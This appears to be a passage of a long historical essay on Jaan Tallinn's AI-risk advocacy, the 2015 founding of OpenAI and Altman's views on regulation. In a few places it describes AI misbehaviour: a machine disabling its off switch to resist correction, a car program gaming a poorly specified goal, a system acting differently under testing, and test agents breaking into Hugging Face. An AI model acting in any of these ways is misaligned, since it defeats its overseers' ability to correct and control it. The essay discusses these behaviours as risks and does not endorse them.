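Tallinn thought the argument for taking AI risk seriously lacked credibility with influential people, who often judge a claim by the reputation of the person making it. He thought his reputation from Skype could help. Concrete Playground's *Intelligence Stairway* announced his 2012 lecture in Sydney on how technological development might come to sustain itself without human input. In October 2013 he spoke to Harvard undergraduates. Eyal writes in *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn highlights X-risk* that he ended the talk with what he jokingly called a "sermon" on the duties of people who develop technology.

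His best-documented appearances of 2014 and early 2015 had very different audiences:

- On 26 February 2014 he gave a public lecture in Cambridge with Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. CSER (2014) counted more than 300 students, professors and members of the public. The abstract by Price, Rees and Tallinn (2014), in *Existential Risk*, warns that the greatest threats to human survival may come from our own technology.
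- On 24 May 2014 he spoke at MIT at the launch of the Future of Life Institute, on a panel that the actor Alan Alda moderated. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of Technology* (2014) lists his subject as long-term AI and the singularity. The other panellists covered genetics, jobs and autonomous weapons.
- On 4 January 2015 he addressed AI researchers and company founders at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. The other speakers in the session were Bostrom, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman.
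- On 16 April 2015 Edge released a 39-minute conversation with him, *Existential Risk* (2015), for a general audience.

He also helped to organise a session on the future of AI at SciFoo, an invitation-only gathering of scientists, later in 2015.

Tallinn's Puerto Rico talk is the most revealing because he was addressing the people who might build the machines. The organisers kept journalists out, but Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, noted on 11 January that most speakers had already posted their talks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) credits Tallinn with helping to pay for the event. The people it names in the group photograph include Hassabis, Musk, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who co-founded OpenAI that December, but not Altman.

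### The bomb and the atmosphere

For its 2015 annual question, Edge asked many scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, began his answer with LA-602, a report by physicists at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project had built the first atomic bombs. The physicists examined whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. Tallinn called the report probably the first research on existential risk, and he wanted AI developers to take at least as much care.

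The physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, were worried about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. If a bomb made the air hot enough, pairs of nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the air around them and cause more fusion. But very hot air also loses energy quickly as radiation, so whether the reaction could spread came down to a ratio:

safety factor = energy lost each second ÷ energy released by fusion each second

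If the safety factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate much higher than they thought likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though in the worst case the safety factor was only about 1.6. They concluded that a runaway reaction was very unlikely, but they asked for further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

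Tallinn placed LA-602 six months before the first nuclear test, which took place in July 1945, but the report is dated August 1946. His point still holds, because Hans Bethe and other physicists had studied the question from 1942 onwards and had concluded that the test was safe.

The comparison supports a duty to investigate before acting, but it is much less help with how to investigate AI. Konopinski and colleagues knew which reaction to fear and which physical laws governed it. The nearest equivalent for AI is Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance, and nobody knows how recalcitrance will change. Pessimistic assumptions also worked well for nitrogen, because even a very high rate of fusion left a margin of safety. With AI, sufficiently pessimistic assumptions about a machine's goals and abilities imply extinction, so they don't help a developer decide whether to go ahead.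 A capable machine, unlike nitrogen, might also behave differently when someone is testing it.

Even in physics, careful people made serious mistakes. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, which they expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. It added so much that the force was equivalent to 15 million tons, and fallout reached inhabited islands.

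Tallinn ended his Edge answer with another nuclear comparison. He wrote that scientists working on fusion had long ago turned from increasing its power to containing it, and that they call this common sense rather than "nuclear ethics". But a fusion reactor can't produce useful energy without containment, because fuel that touches the walls cools down and the reaction stops. An AI company can sell a model that is useful on most days and dangerous on a few, so it has a weaker commercial reason than reactor designers do to solve the problem.

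In Puerto Rico, Tallinn used LA-602 to answer people who dismissed AI risk because there have always been prophets of doom. He objected that they were lumping sober scientists together with cranks. He was right that earlier false alarms don't refute a specific argument, but LA-602 earned respect because anyone competent could check its calculation. The case about AI had no comparable calculation in 2015. Tallinn partly conceded this when he urged safety organisations to write code and build formal models so that people would stop mistaking their work for "post-modernist babbling".

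He also told his audience that anyone who used the doomsayer argument against scientists was killing a thousand children by making a catastrophe more likely. For that to be true, with about two billion children in the world, each use would have to raise the risk of extinction by one in two million. He gave no reason to think it did, so the figure is best read as rhetoric.

### What he thought the main danger was

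Tallinn and Altman both feared machines that would harm people without hating them. Tallinn told Edge that humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, not their speed or their hands. He said people should avoid ending up like gorillas, with a smarter agent controlling their environment. He credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the point that people should worry about machines' competence rather than their malice.

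He also borrowed an example from Russell that Altman's essay could have used. Suppose that someone programs a self-driving car to reach its destination as quickly as possible. The passengers arrive covered in vomit, with police helicopters in pursuit. A speed limit helps less than one might hope, because the program can still accelerate and brake as hard as the car allows. If the car starts and finishes at a standstill, and brakes as hard as it accelerates, then

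journey time = distance ÷ top speed + top speed ÷ acceleration

A one-kilometre journey with a speed limit of 20 metres per second takes 60 seconds at a gentle acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. It takes 52 seconds at an acceleration of 10, which is about as strong as gravity. A program that minimises only travel time will always choose the faster journey, however the passengers feel. If the programmer then limits acceleration, the program may save time by swerving, because it can push anything its goal leaves out to an extreme.

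Programmers normally fix such mistakes in the next version. Tallinn told Edge that this method could fail once a machine understood what its makers were doing, because it would then have a reason to disable its off switch as a means to its goals. Altman's essay did not make this argument. Tallinn pointed to research on *corrigibility*, the design of machines that let people correct them or turn them off.

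Tallinn and Altman disagreed most sharply about evolution. Altman described humanity's possible disappearance as "the system working as designed". Seven weeks earlier, in Puerto Rico, Tallinn had dismissed almost the same idea, that a machine takeover might be a natural step in cosmic evolution, as "ersatz humility". He said he answered it by asking people whether they had children. The question gives a reason to resist, which Altman's essay did not, though it doesn't prove that humanity deserves to survive and has less force with people who have no children.

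Tallinn ranked the dangers less firmly than Altman did. He told Edge that AI was one of several technologies that could threaten humanity, along with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. In his written answer, he set AI apart as a "meta-technology", one that can develop further technologies, perhaps by itself. But he gave a tighter schedule for solving the problem. Altman wrote that superhuman machines were probably still decades away, while Tallinn said that humanity needed answers to old philosophical questions, in computer code, within "a decade or two". These questions included how to reconcile the conflicting interests of 7 to 10 billion people and how much weight to give to animals.

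### Research before law

Altman discussed the role of governments in his second essay. Tallinn had told the Puerto Rico conference that politics was "a very blunt instrument" whose side effects usually outweighed the intended effects. He wanted campaigners to promote only policies with predictably good side effects, and only after building agreement. He also worried that public hysteria would damage the still-new trust between safety campaigners and AI researchers.

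Tallinn hadn't changed his mind by April 2015, a few weeks after Altman's second essay. He told Edge that it was too early to know what social structures could contain powerful technology, and that "we need more research". That research was meant to make AI beneficial, so that more competence leads to results people want, and robust, so that it doesn't drift off course when it starts to develop further generations of AI. He held everyone involved responsible for the results, including those who fund technology and those who regulate it, but left open what regulators should do.

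He had some reason to put research first. Altman's operating rules for the first superhuman machine failed because nobody knew how to carry them out, and only research could change that. But governments could have introduced reporting requirements in 2015 without a research breakthrough.

Tallinn's own account of technology also suggested a larger role for law than he gave it. He argued that technology usually turns out well because the market rewards products that people value. When a technology becomes too powerful for the market to steer, or people develop it outside the market, as armies do, something else has to steer it. In Puerto Rico he explained why developers' good intentions might not be enough, using an essay by Scott Alexander about situations in which everyone follows their own incentives and ends up worse off. For example, if two companies each spend six months on safety, neither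 falls behind, but if only one does, it loses six months to the other. Each company may therefore skip the work whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer that neither skipped it. A law that binds both companies is one of the standard solutions, but Tallinn didn't propose one. He called for a "culture of care" inside AI organisations, which could help a careful company but wouldn't stop its rivals from overtaking it.

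He also compared AI development to launching a rocket, saying that developers should first maximise acceleration and that steering should gradually become their main concern. This was surprising advice from a safety campaigner to an audience of AI developers. It is hard to reconcile with his statement earlier in the talk that capability and constraint must advance "in concert", or with how real rockets work, since they need guidance from liftoff.

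### Investing to be heard

Tallinn donated to organisations that studied existential risk and bought shares in companies that were building AI. He called buying shares "invest-to-be-heard", and explained that owning part of a start-up let him hang around in its kitchen and talk about safety to anyone who would listen.

In early 2011, Tallinn walked up to Demis Hassabis after a conference presentation. Their conversations led Tallinn to invest in DeepMind and join its board. He later did the same, to a lesser degree, with Vicarious, a Californian AI company. He wasn't always comfortable with his investments. Over lunch, Hassabis showed him a video of DeepMind's Atari program, which had also impressed Altman. The program had learned to win at *Breakout* by sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. Tallinn marvelled at it as a technologist, but it also struck him as a toy model of how an AI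 disaster would begin, with an unexpected ability that appeared suddenly.

In Puerto Rico, Tallinn reported that the approach seemed to work. Both companies had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, and DeepMind had helped to organise the conference. This is modest evidence, because signing a letter requires little of a company and Tallinn was judging his own strategy. DeepMind's founders were also interested in safety before he arrived, so we can't tell how much he added. His formal influence there didn't last. Google bought the company in 2014, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as a former investor and director.

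In his second essay, Altman hoped that investors would help enforce the law. Tallinn used small investments in existing AI companies to get people there to listen to him. Altman became more involved in the industry that December, when he co-founded OpenAI.

Tallinn made his most important investment six years later. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, reports that he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million, and that his stake is now worth about $18 billion. One could argue that someone who cared less about safety would otherwise have taken his place, but the money also helped create another competitor in the race he had warned about. Tallinn acknowledged this in April 2023, when he told the news site Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that founding one was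 also a form of proliferation. By then he thought his strategy of investing in AI companies to make them safer had failed.

### From steering to stopping

Tallinn's view of politics had begun to change before he invested in Anthropic. Palladium titled its 2019 interview with him *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'*, quoting him on the possibility of controlling the hardware that AI needs. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and discussed it with the podcaster Nathan Labenz in the institute's *Special*. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

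Tallinn went further in a BBC interview in December 2026, saying that people could die out within the next few years if AI escaped human control. *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity* (The News International, 2026) gives the period as five years. Tallinn didn't think any government had understood what was about to happen. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) quotes him as saying of the training of new models, "that process needs to stop".

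His main reason was the process he had described in 2015 with the word "meta-technology". According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he argued that AI's abilities are growing exponentially because people increasingly use AI to create new ones, and that models could begin to improve themselves without human involvement. He suggested that people could keep using existing models while they prepared to take the next steps more carefully. Although he had expected in 2015 that the side effects of politics would outweigh its benefits, he now saw some encouraging signs, including the Trump administration's decision to block the release of one of the most advanced models from Anthropic, a company in which he held shares.

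Those shares give readers a reason to examine his motives, but it isn't clear whether he would gain or lose from a halt to training. A halt could cost Anthropic a lot of money, since investors expect better models from it, and a person who argues against his own financial interest is more likely to be sincere. On the other hand, a company with one of the best existing models might profit from a rule that let it keep selling that model and stopped its rivals from catching up.

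A moratorium would interrupt self-improvement at the point where one generation of AI produces the next. It wouldn't stop people from using today's models to look for better training methods, or from building more data centres. When it ended, companies could apply several years of discoveries at once, and progress might jump. The value of the delay would depend on how much safety research people did in the meantime, and Tallinn had been asking for that research in 2015.

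Governments would also have to decide what counts as training and detect anyone who continued in secret. The obvious tool is a limit on computing power, but a moratorium that set it at California's threshold of 10^26 calculations would have allowed Anthropic to train most of its 2026 Claude models. Dina reports Anthropic's statement that most of them took fewer calculations than that.

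## From the call for regulation to the founding of OpenAI, March to December 2015

In March 2015, Altman asked governments to regulate superhuman machines. Nine months later, he and his co-founders announced OpenAI, a laboratory they hoped would build such machines. Jaan Tallinn moved in the opposite direction over about fifteen years, from investing in AI companies to asking them to stop training new models.

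Most of the record of those months comes from Musk's lawsuits. Emails between Musk and Altman survive from 25 May onwards, and OpenAI has published some of them itself, so their wording is reliable. For March and April, the only source is Musk's complaint of February 2024, in which his lawyers wanted to show that Altman had won Musk's trust by sharing his fears about AI. In a second complaint that August, Musk accused Altman of feigning those fears (Legal Tech Monitor, 2024). A jury heard that case in 2026.

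### A letter to the government

According to the first complaint, Altman contacted Musk later in March and asked if he wanted to help draft an open letter to the US government about AI. They started writing it and asking influential people in technology to sign. In April, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told Musk that several people had mentioned a letter to the President calling for regulation.

Musk defended regulation, replying that "if done well" it could speed up AI in the long term. Without the comfort of oversight, he wrote, an AI might do great harm and the public might then have research banned. Altman's second essay had argued that rules should slow down dangerous developments, whereas Musk presented them as protection for the industry, much as aircraft safety rules make people more willing to fly. Musk was writing to the head of a company that such rules would affect, so he had a reason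 to choose the argument most likely to appeal to the recipient.

According to the complaint, five days after getting in touch, Hassabis announced the first meeting of the ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. Musk was invited to join and offered to host the meeting at SpaceX. He came away thinking that the board was a façade meant to slow down regulation. The timing fits his suspicion but doesn't prove it, since Google had promised the board more than a year earlier. Musk also says that he met President Obama in 2015 and argued for regulation, but that nothing came of it.

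### The email of 25 May

At 9:10 p.m. on 25 May, Altman sent Musk the email that led to OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would earn as much as people at a successful start-up if the project worked. He added that they would obviously comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

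Altman used the impossibility of stopping AI as a reason to join in developing it. His second essay had proposed only monitoring AI and making it safer, so this was not an argument against regulation, and he didn't treat it as one. But even if AI can't be stopped, it may be possible to slow it down, and a new competitor may speed it up.

Altman didn't say why Google would be a bad winner, but Musk had his own reason. He claims that in 2013 he warned Google co-founder Larry Page that AI might make humans extinct. According to Musk, Page replied that this would merely be "the next stage of evolution" and called him a "specist" for preferring his own species. Musk gave this account while suing a competitor. The remark about evolution is also close to what Altman had written in February, though Altman thought people should fight it.

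Even if Google would be less careful, a second laboratory could make things worse. Suppose that competition between the two makes both hurry, which adds some risk whoever wins. Then

change in the chance of disaster = risk added by the race − chance that the new lab wins × (chance of disaster if Google wins − chance of disaster if the new lab wins)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of disaster is 20% if Google wins and 10% if the new lab wins, and that the new lab has a 30% chance of winning. The chance of a better winner then lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. If the lab's entry also intensifies the race and that adds more than 3 points, the world would have been safer without the lab. Altman's email covers only the benefit of a better winner, not the risk added by the race.

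The Manhattan Project, whose name he borrowed, illustrates the same problem. Its physicists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building one, but the work at Los Alamos continued. Although Google was a much more serious competitor in AI than Germany had been in atomic weapons, the precedent shows that a project begun to beat a rival can continue after the reason for it is gone.

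### "Great companies"

Less than two weeks after that email, Altman made his most quoted remark about AI. Mike Curtis, Airbnb's head of engineering, was interviewing him on stage at the company's Open Air 2015 conference. *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015) quotes him as saying "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", followed by a promise of great companies in the meantime. *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, from Tom's Guide, gives a longer version that includes the words "sort of lead to" and describes the companies as "created with serious machine learning".

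Taken literally, this goes further than the first essay, which ranked superhuman machines above other threats but did not predict that they would end the world. It is also plainly a joke. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, calls it "at least partially in jest", which seems right, because Altman then told Curtis more soberly that if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, noted that this was about 10,000 times the size of the Future of Life Institute's grant programme. The US government spent roughly $140 billion that year on all research and development. Altman also said he had recently invested in a company that did AI safety research, but did not name it.

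Tom's Guide rightly complains that people share the quotation without its second half and without mentioning that it long predates ChatGPT. Even at that early date, though, Altman was more than an observer. His audience took him for an investor talking about a market, but he had already asked Musk about building the technology himself.

In the same interview, Altman said people would rather live beside a coal plant than a nuclear one because they are more sensitive to "theatrical extreme risk" than to the slow and boring kind. A sceptic could use this against his first essay, since extinction by machine is also a theatrical risk. Altman would have to answer that theatrical risks are sometimes real, and that this one has to be judged on the argument for it.

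### The plan of 24 June

A month after his first email, Altman sent Musk a plan in five parts. The lab's mission would be "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future, which seemed safest to him, and added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View.

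A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. All five were known for their work in technology companies, and none was an AI researcher or an elected official. Altman thought the person running the lab probably shouldn't be one of the five, which would have separated the people doing the work from those judging it. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were not among the donors or officers that OpenAI announced in December.

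Altman also tried to keep money from influencing the researchers' decisions. They would receive a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator, so that their gains would not depend on what they built. A stake in hundreds of unrelated start-ups would give them much less reason to release a product early than a stake in the product itself would. But Y Combinator might invest in companies that used the lab's work. Musk objected to the mix of salary and shares in November, saying that it "muddies the alignment of incentives".

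In the last part, Altman suggested holding the regulation letter until the lab got going. He could then release it with a message saying he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed, now that they were doing this. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory and suspected that more people would support the letter once the lab was public. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) takes this to be a letter from the lab, but the complaint dates the letter to March, before there was any plan for a lab.

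Musk replied that night, "Agree on all." Delaying the letter had advantages. A developer who asks for limits on its own work is more persuasive than an investor who asks for limits on other people's, and readers would have known about Altman's interest. But the delay also meant that the lab would face no new rules while it was being set up, and that the letter now depended on a project that might never start.

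### What became of the letter

Musk's lawyers say the letter came out on 28 October 2015 with more than 11,000 signatures, including those of Musk, Stephen Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They have almost certainly confused it with another letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which carries that date, 11,251 signatures and the same three names.

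The institute had released its letter in January, before Altman wrote either essay. Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the same day, already lists Musk and Hawking as signatories. The October date may only be when somebody added the page to the institute's website.

The institute's letter also differs in content. It calls for research on making AI robust and beneficial, but it doesn't address a government or call for regulation. Hassabis had signed it, so he is unlikely to have heard about it as a rumour in April. Publication in October would also have gone against the plan to hold the regulation letter until the lab was running.

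There is no sign that Altman ever published the letter he had proposed to Musk. He mentions the project in his email of 24 June, but it does not appear in the correspondence after that. By December, the time he had chosen for releasing the letter had passed.

### The second key

Altman spent the summer and autumn looking for people and money for the lab, and approached Greg Brockman, formerly of Stripe, among others. On 6 October, when the public still knew nothing about the lab, he and Musk appeared on stage together at a *Vanity Fair* summit in San Francisco, as a photograph in WBUR's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI for choosing profits over 'the benefit of humanity'* shows.

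That month Altman suggested starting with $100 million and a "Safety Board". He and Musk would be its first members, and three more might join over the following year. He called the board the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, a phrase that recalls missile silos, where two officers must each turn a key to launch. Musk answered that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

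The second key in a missile silo is a safeguard because a different person holds it. Here, Altman and Musk were behind the project and would also, at first, have decided by themselves whether its work was safe to release. Outsiders might have joined in those decisions later.

By 20 November Altman had a more formal plan. The lab, then called YC AI, would be a non-profit. Its board would start with Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who was then at Google, and would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Musk replied that the lab should be independent of Y Combinator and would probably do better as an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had questioned the non-profit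 structure from the start. Within days of his reply, though, Musk himself proposed an independent charity.

The rule had a large gap because it covered only the release of technology. In the second essay, Altman had worried about a machine getting out of control during development, before any release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a board that only approved releases would not yet have reviewed them.

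Musk also enlarged the project, or at least its publicity. On 22 November he told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wrote that they should announce $1 billion and that he would cover whatever others didn't provide. He suggested the name "Freemind", in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", and Altman suggested "Axon". By Musk's account, he later came up with "OpenAI".

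### Incorporation and launch

OpenAI's founders filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December. As quoted in the complaint, the corporation's purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology would benefit the public, and the corporation would seek to make it open source "when applicable", which left OpenAI to decide when that was. The Verge gives a different text under the same date, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which probably comes from a later amendment. The passages in the complaint don't mention safety or the board's veto over dangerous releases, though a veto would normally be in the bylaws, a separate document.

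On the same morning, Altman and Musk exchanged drafts of the announcement. Musk thought its whole point was to attract talent. Both drafts called for spreading AI widely and opposed concentrating its power, and neither mentioned danger.

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. It said that donors had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The donors included the founders, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator. Musk said in his complaint that he donated a little over $44 million between 2016 and 2020, and that this was most of the early funding. That would mean OpenAI received only a small part of the $1 billion in its early years.

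Researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish their work, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) simplified this into a promise to make any advances public.

The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". That phrase covers both accidents and misuse, the two dangers in Altman's second essay. The founders did not mention extinction or regulation. In the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) made that day in *OpenAI Announced*, they wrote that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI's page today says only "as possible". A quotation that Scott Alexander published six days after the launch also lacks "safely", so it is unclear when the word disappeared or whether anyone meant anything by removing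 it.

OpenAI was competing with DeepMind from the day it launched, a race that Altman's first email had not mentioned. That morning, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make the whole team massive counter-offers, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding researcher's salary. In February 2016 Musk warned Brockman that without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind". The competition for staff gave both laboratories a stronger reason to produce results quickly, though it doesn't prove that anyone became less careful.

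### Are many AIs safer than one?

In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy about OpenAI's launch, Altman argued that distributing AI widely would be safe. Levy asked what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used OpenAI's work. Altman replied that most humans are good and that "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements". He said that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought the real danger was a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

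The argument depends heavily on whether defending is as easy as attacking. Suppose that one person in a hundred would use a powerful AI to cause a disaster, and that each person's intentions are independent of everyone else's. The table compares a world where one attacker is enough with a world where attackers succeed only if they outnumber the defenders.

| People with a powerful AI | Chance of disaster if one attacker is enough | Chance of disaster if attackers must outnumber defenders |
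|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | practically zero |

Altman was thinking of the right-hand column, which fits a contest such as an attempt to seize power by force. His first essay has a good example for the middle column, an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill. Most of the harm would happen before the good majority noticed, however many AIs they had.

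His argument also works better for misuse than for accidents, because people's intentions vary but copies of a program have the same flaws. If everybody runs the same open-source system and it fails in some rare situation, every copy will fail there. A system would protect people from another system's failures only if the two came from developers who had made different mistakes.

### Alexander's reply

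Scott Alexander answered on 17 December in the Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* He began with a parable set in 1920, in which the rich and clever realise that atomic bombs are coming and fear that one country will control all the uranium. They pay for research and discover a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but which destroys half the planet if the builder makes a small mistake. Then they post the instructions to every household. This solves the problem of monopoly, but the human race is wiped out within a week.

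He thought the contest that mattered was between Dr. Good, who would test a powerful AI for as long as it took, and Dr. Amoral, who just wanted to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which she loses if she publishes. Suppose she has found the basic principles, needs nine months to make a machine safe, and is a year ahead of him. If she keeps quiet, her safe machine is ready three months before he catches up. If she publishes, he or anyone else who is willing to skip the testing and has a big enough computer can switch on a machine nine months before hers is ready.

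Alexander's case rests on two assumptions. One is that people may be unable to control a superhuman machine, in which case it hardly matters how evenly they share it. The other is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in perhaps a month. He pointed out that evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more. He thought that if the last stretch is so short, a program as clever as a cow might need little more than extra simulated neurons to overtake us.

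He then asked what kind of future OpenAI was trying to prevent. If AI develops slowly and people can control it, a monopoly would resemble Microsoft's Windows monopoly, which competitors eroded and governments could have broken up. If it develops suddenly but people can still control it, Dr. Evil is a real threat and nobody should send him the research. If it develops suddenly and nobody can control it, publishing helps Dr. Amoral. He argued that openness was not worth its risks in any of these cases. He feared that the founders had acted out of desperation because the race had already begun.

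OpenAI's founders answered only in private. On 2 January 2016 someone, apparently Hassabis, sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that open source would not solve the safety problem. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

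Sutskever's answer concedes much of what Alexander wanted. It also fits the earlier plans, which had always allowed for withholding some things. But Altman had told Levy that any work the group did would be available to everyone, so Alexander was criticising the policy Altman had described in public. And the answer works only if the lab can tell when it is getting close. In a hard takeoff the lab would have little warning, and Dr. Amoral could already have read its papers.

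There are other replies to Alexander:

- Evolution is a poor guide to how hard the last stretch is for engineers. The step from spears to bombs also owes a great deal to language and writing, which let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Adding another zero to the number of simulated neurons takes at least ten times the memory, which slows down anyone who can't afford it.
- AI has not jumped from cow to superhuman in a month. Almost eleven years have passed since the essay, and developers have been able to study many generations of imperfect systems on the way. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is a reason to keep the possibility of a jump in mind.
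- He was too relaxed about concentrated power. He wrote that Google taking over the world did not belong on the same scale as the likely destruction of humanity. But a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, and a superhuman machine is one of the few things that might make such a tyranny possible.
- He relied on governments to step in against a monopoly. Altman had written his second essay because they were not yet doing anything of the kind.

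These replies do not refute Alexander's central point, that distribution protects people only from a machine its users can control. OpenAI had not explained how users would do that. His case is weakest on the speed of the jump. If progress is gradual, publishing lets many more researchers find faults in early systems while those systems are still too weak to do much damage.

### From the essays to the lab

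The table compares the two essays with the plans that Altman and his co-founders made between May and December.

| | Essays, February and March | Lab, May to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Safety "a first-class requirement" in private; possible damage to society in public | Kept, but much milder in public |
| Who builds it | Probably a well-funded group of very smart people | Altman gathers such a group | Kept, as a plan instead of a forecast |
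| Regulation | Governments should regulate development | Support for all regulation in private; no letter, and no mention at the launch | Postponed, then dropped |
| Safeguards | Isolated computers, human approval and outside review during development | The lab's own board approves dangerous releases | Replaced by a narrower check |
| Methods | Companies may keep them secret | Papers, code and patents for everyone, with exceptions | Reversed |
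| Rivals | Rules slow down the bad guys | The lab gets there before Google | Replaced |
| Use of the first machine | No effect on the world, apart from detecting others | Available to everyone, to empower individuals | Reversed |
| Money | Public grants for groups that comply | Private donations | Replaced |
| The long term | Perhaps a merger of humans and machines | AI as "an extension of individual human wills" | Partly kept |

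Altman's biggest reversal was about the purpose of the first superhuman machine. In March he wanted it to watch for others like it and otherwise leave the world alone. In June he wanted to use it to empower individuals, and by December he expected it to be open to everybody. He had good reason to give up the March rule, which was impossible to carry out. But the rule was meant to keep a powerful machine from doing something its makers hadn't foreseen, and wide distribution doesn't address that danger.

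Openness did make up for some of what Altman dropped. He had wanted outsiders to review parts of the code, and anyone can review code that a lab has published. But they can do so only after the lab has written it and probably run it, and a reviewer who finds something alarming lacks the power a regulator could have had to stop the work.

Who would do the checking changed just as much. Under the rules proposed in the second essay, companies would have shown their systems to officials with no stake in them. The November plan instead left the decision to release something dangerous to a board made up of three founders of the lab and two members they would choose.

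## What Altman has said about danger and regulation since 2016

OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 mentioned neither extinction nor regulation. Altman has since returned to both subjects while heading a company that any new rules would bind. His statements about the danger have been fairly consistent, though his language varies with his audience. His position on what governments should do changed considerably, then partly changed back.

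### From the launch to ChatGPT

Altman wrote little about regulation in OpenAI's first years. In *The Merge*, a December 2017 blog post, he still expected conflict between two species that both wanted to dominate the planet. He thought the best outcome was probably a merger of humans and machines, which he had also suggested in the second essay. He called for worldwide coordination but did not propose an agency or a law.

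OpenAI meanwhile made rules for itself. In its April 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. In 2019, the year Altman became chief executive, the company held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. By March 2021, in *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman was asking the government for a tax on large companies and land that would give every American adult a share of the wealth AI produced.

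### Learning from weak systems

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI published Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". He planned to keep releasing systems while they were still weak, so that people and governments would have time to adapt and developers would learn from mistakes while the stakes were low. He hoped this would leave fewer situations in which they had only one chance to get things right. He also thought that developers might need to slow down together at critical moments.

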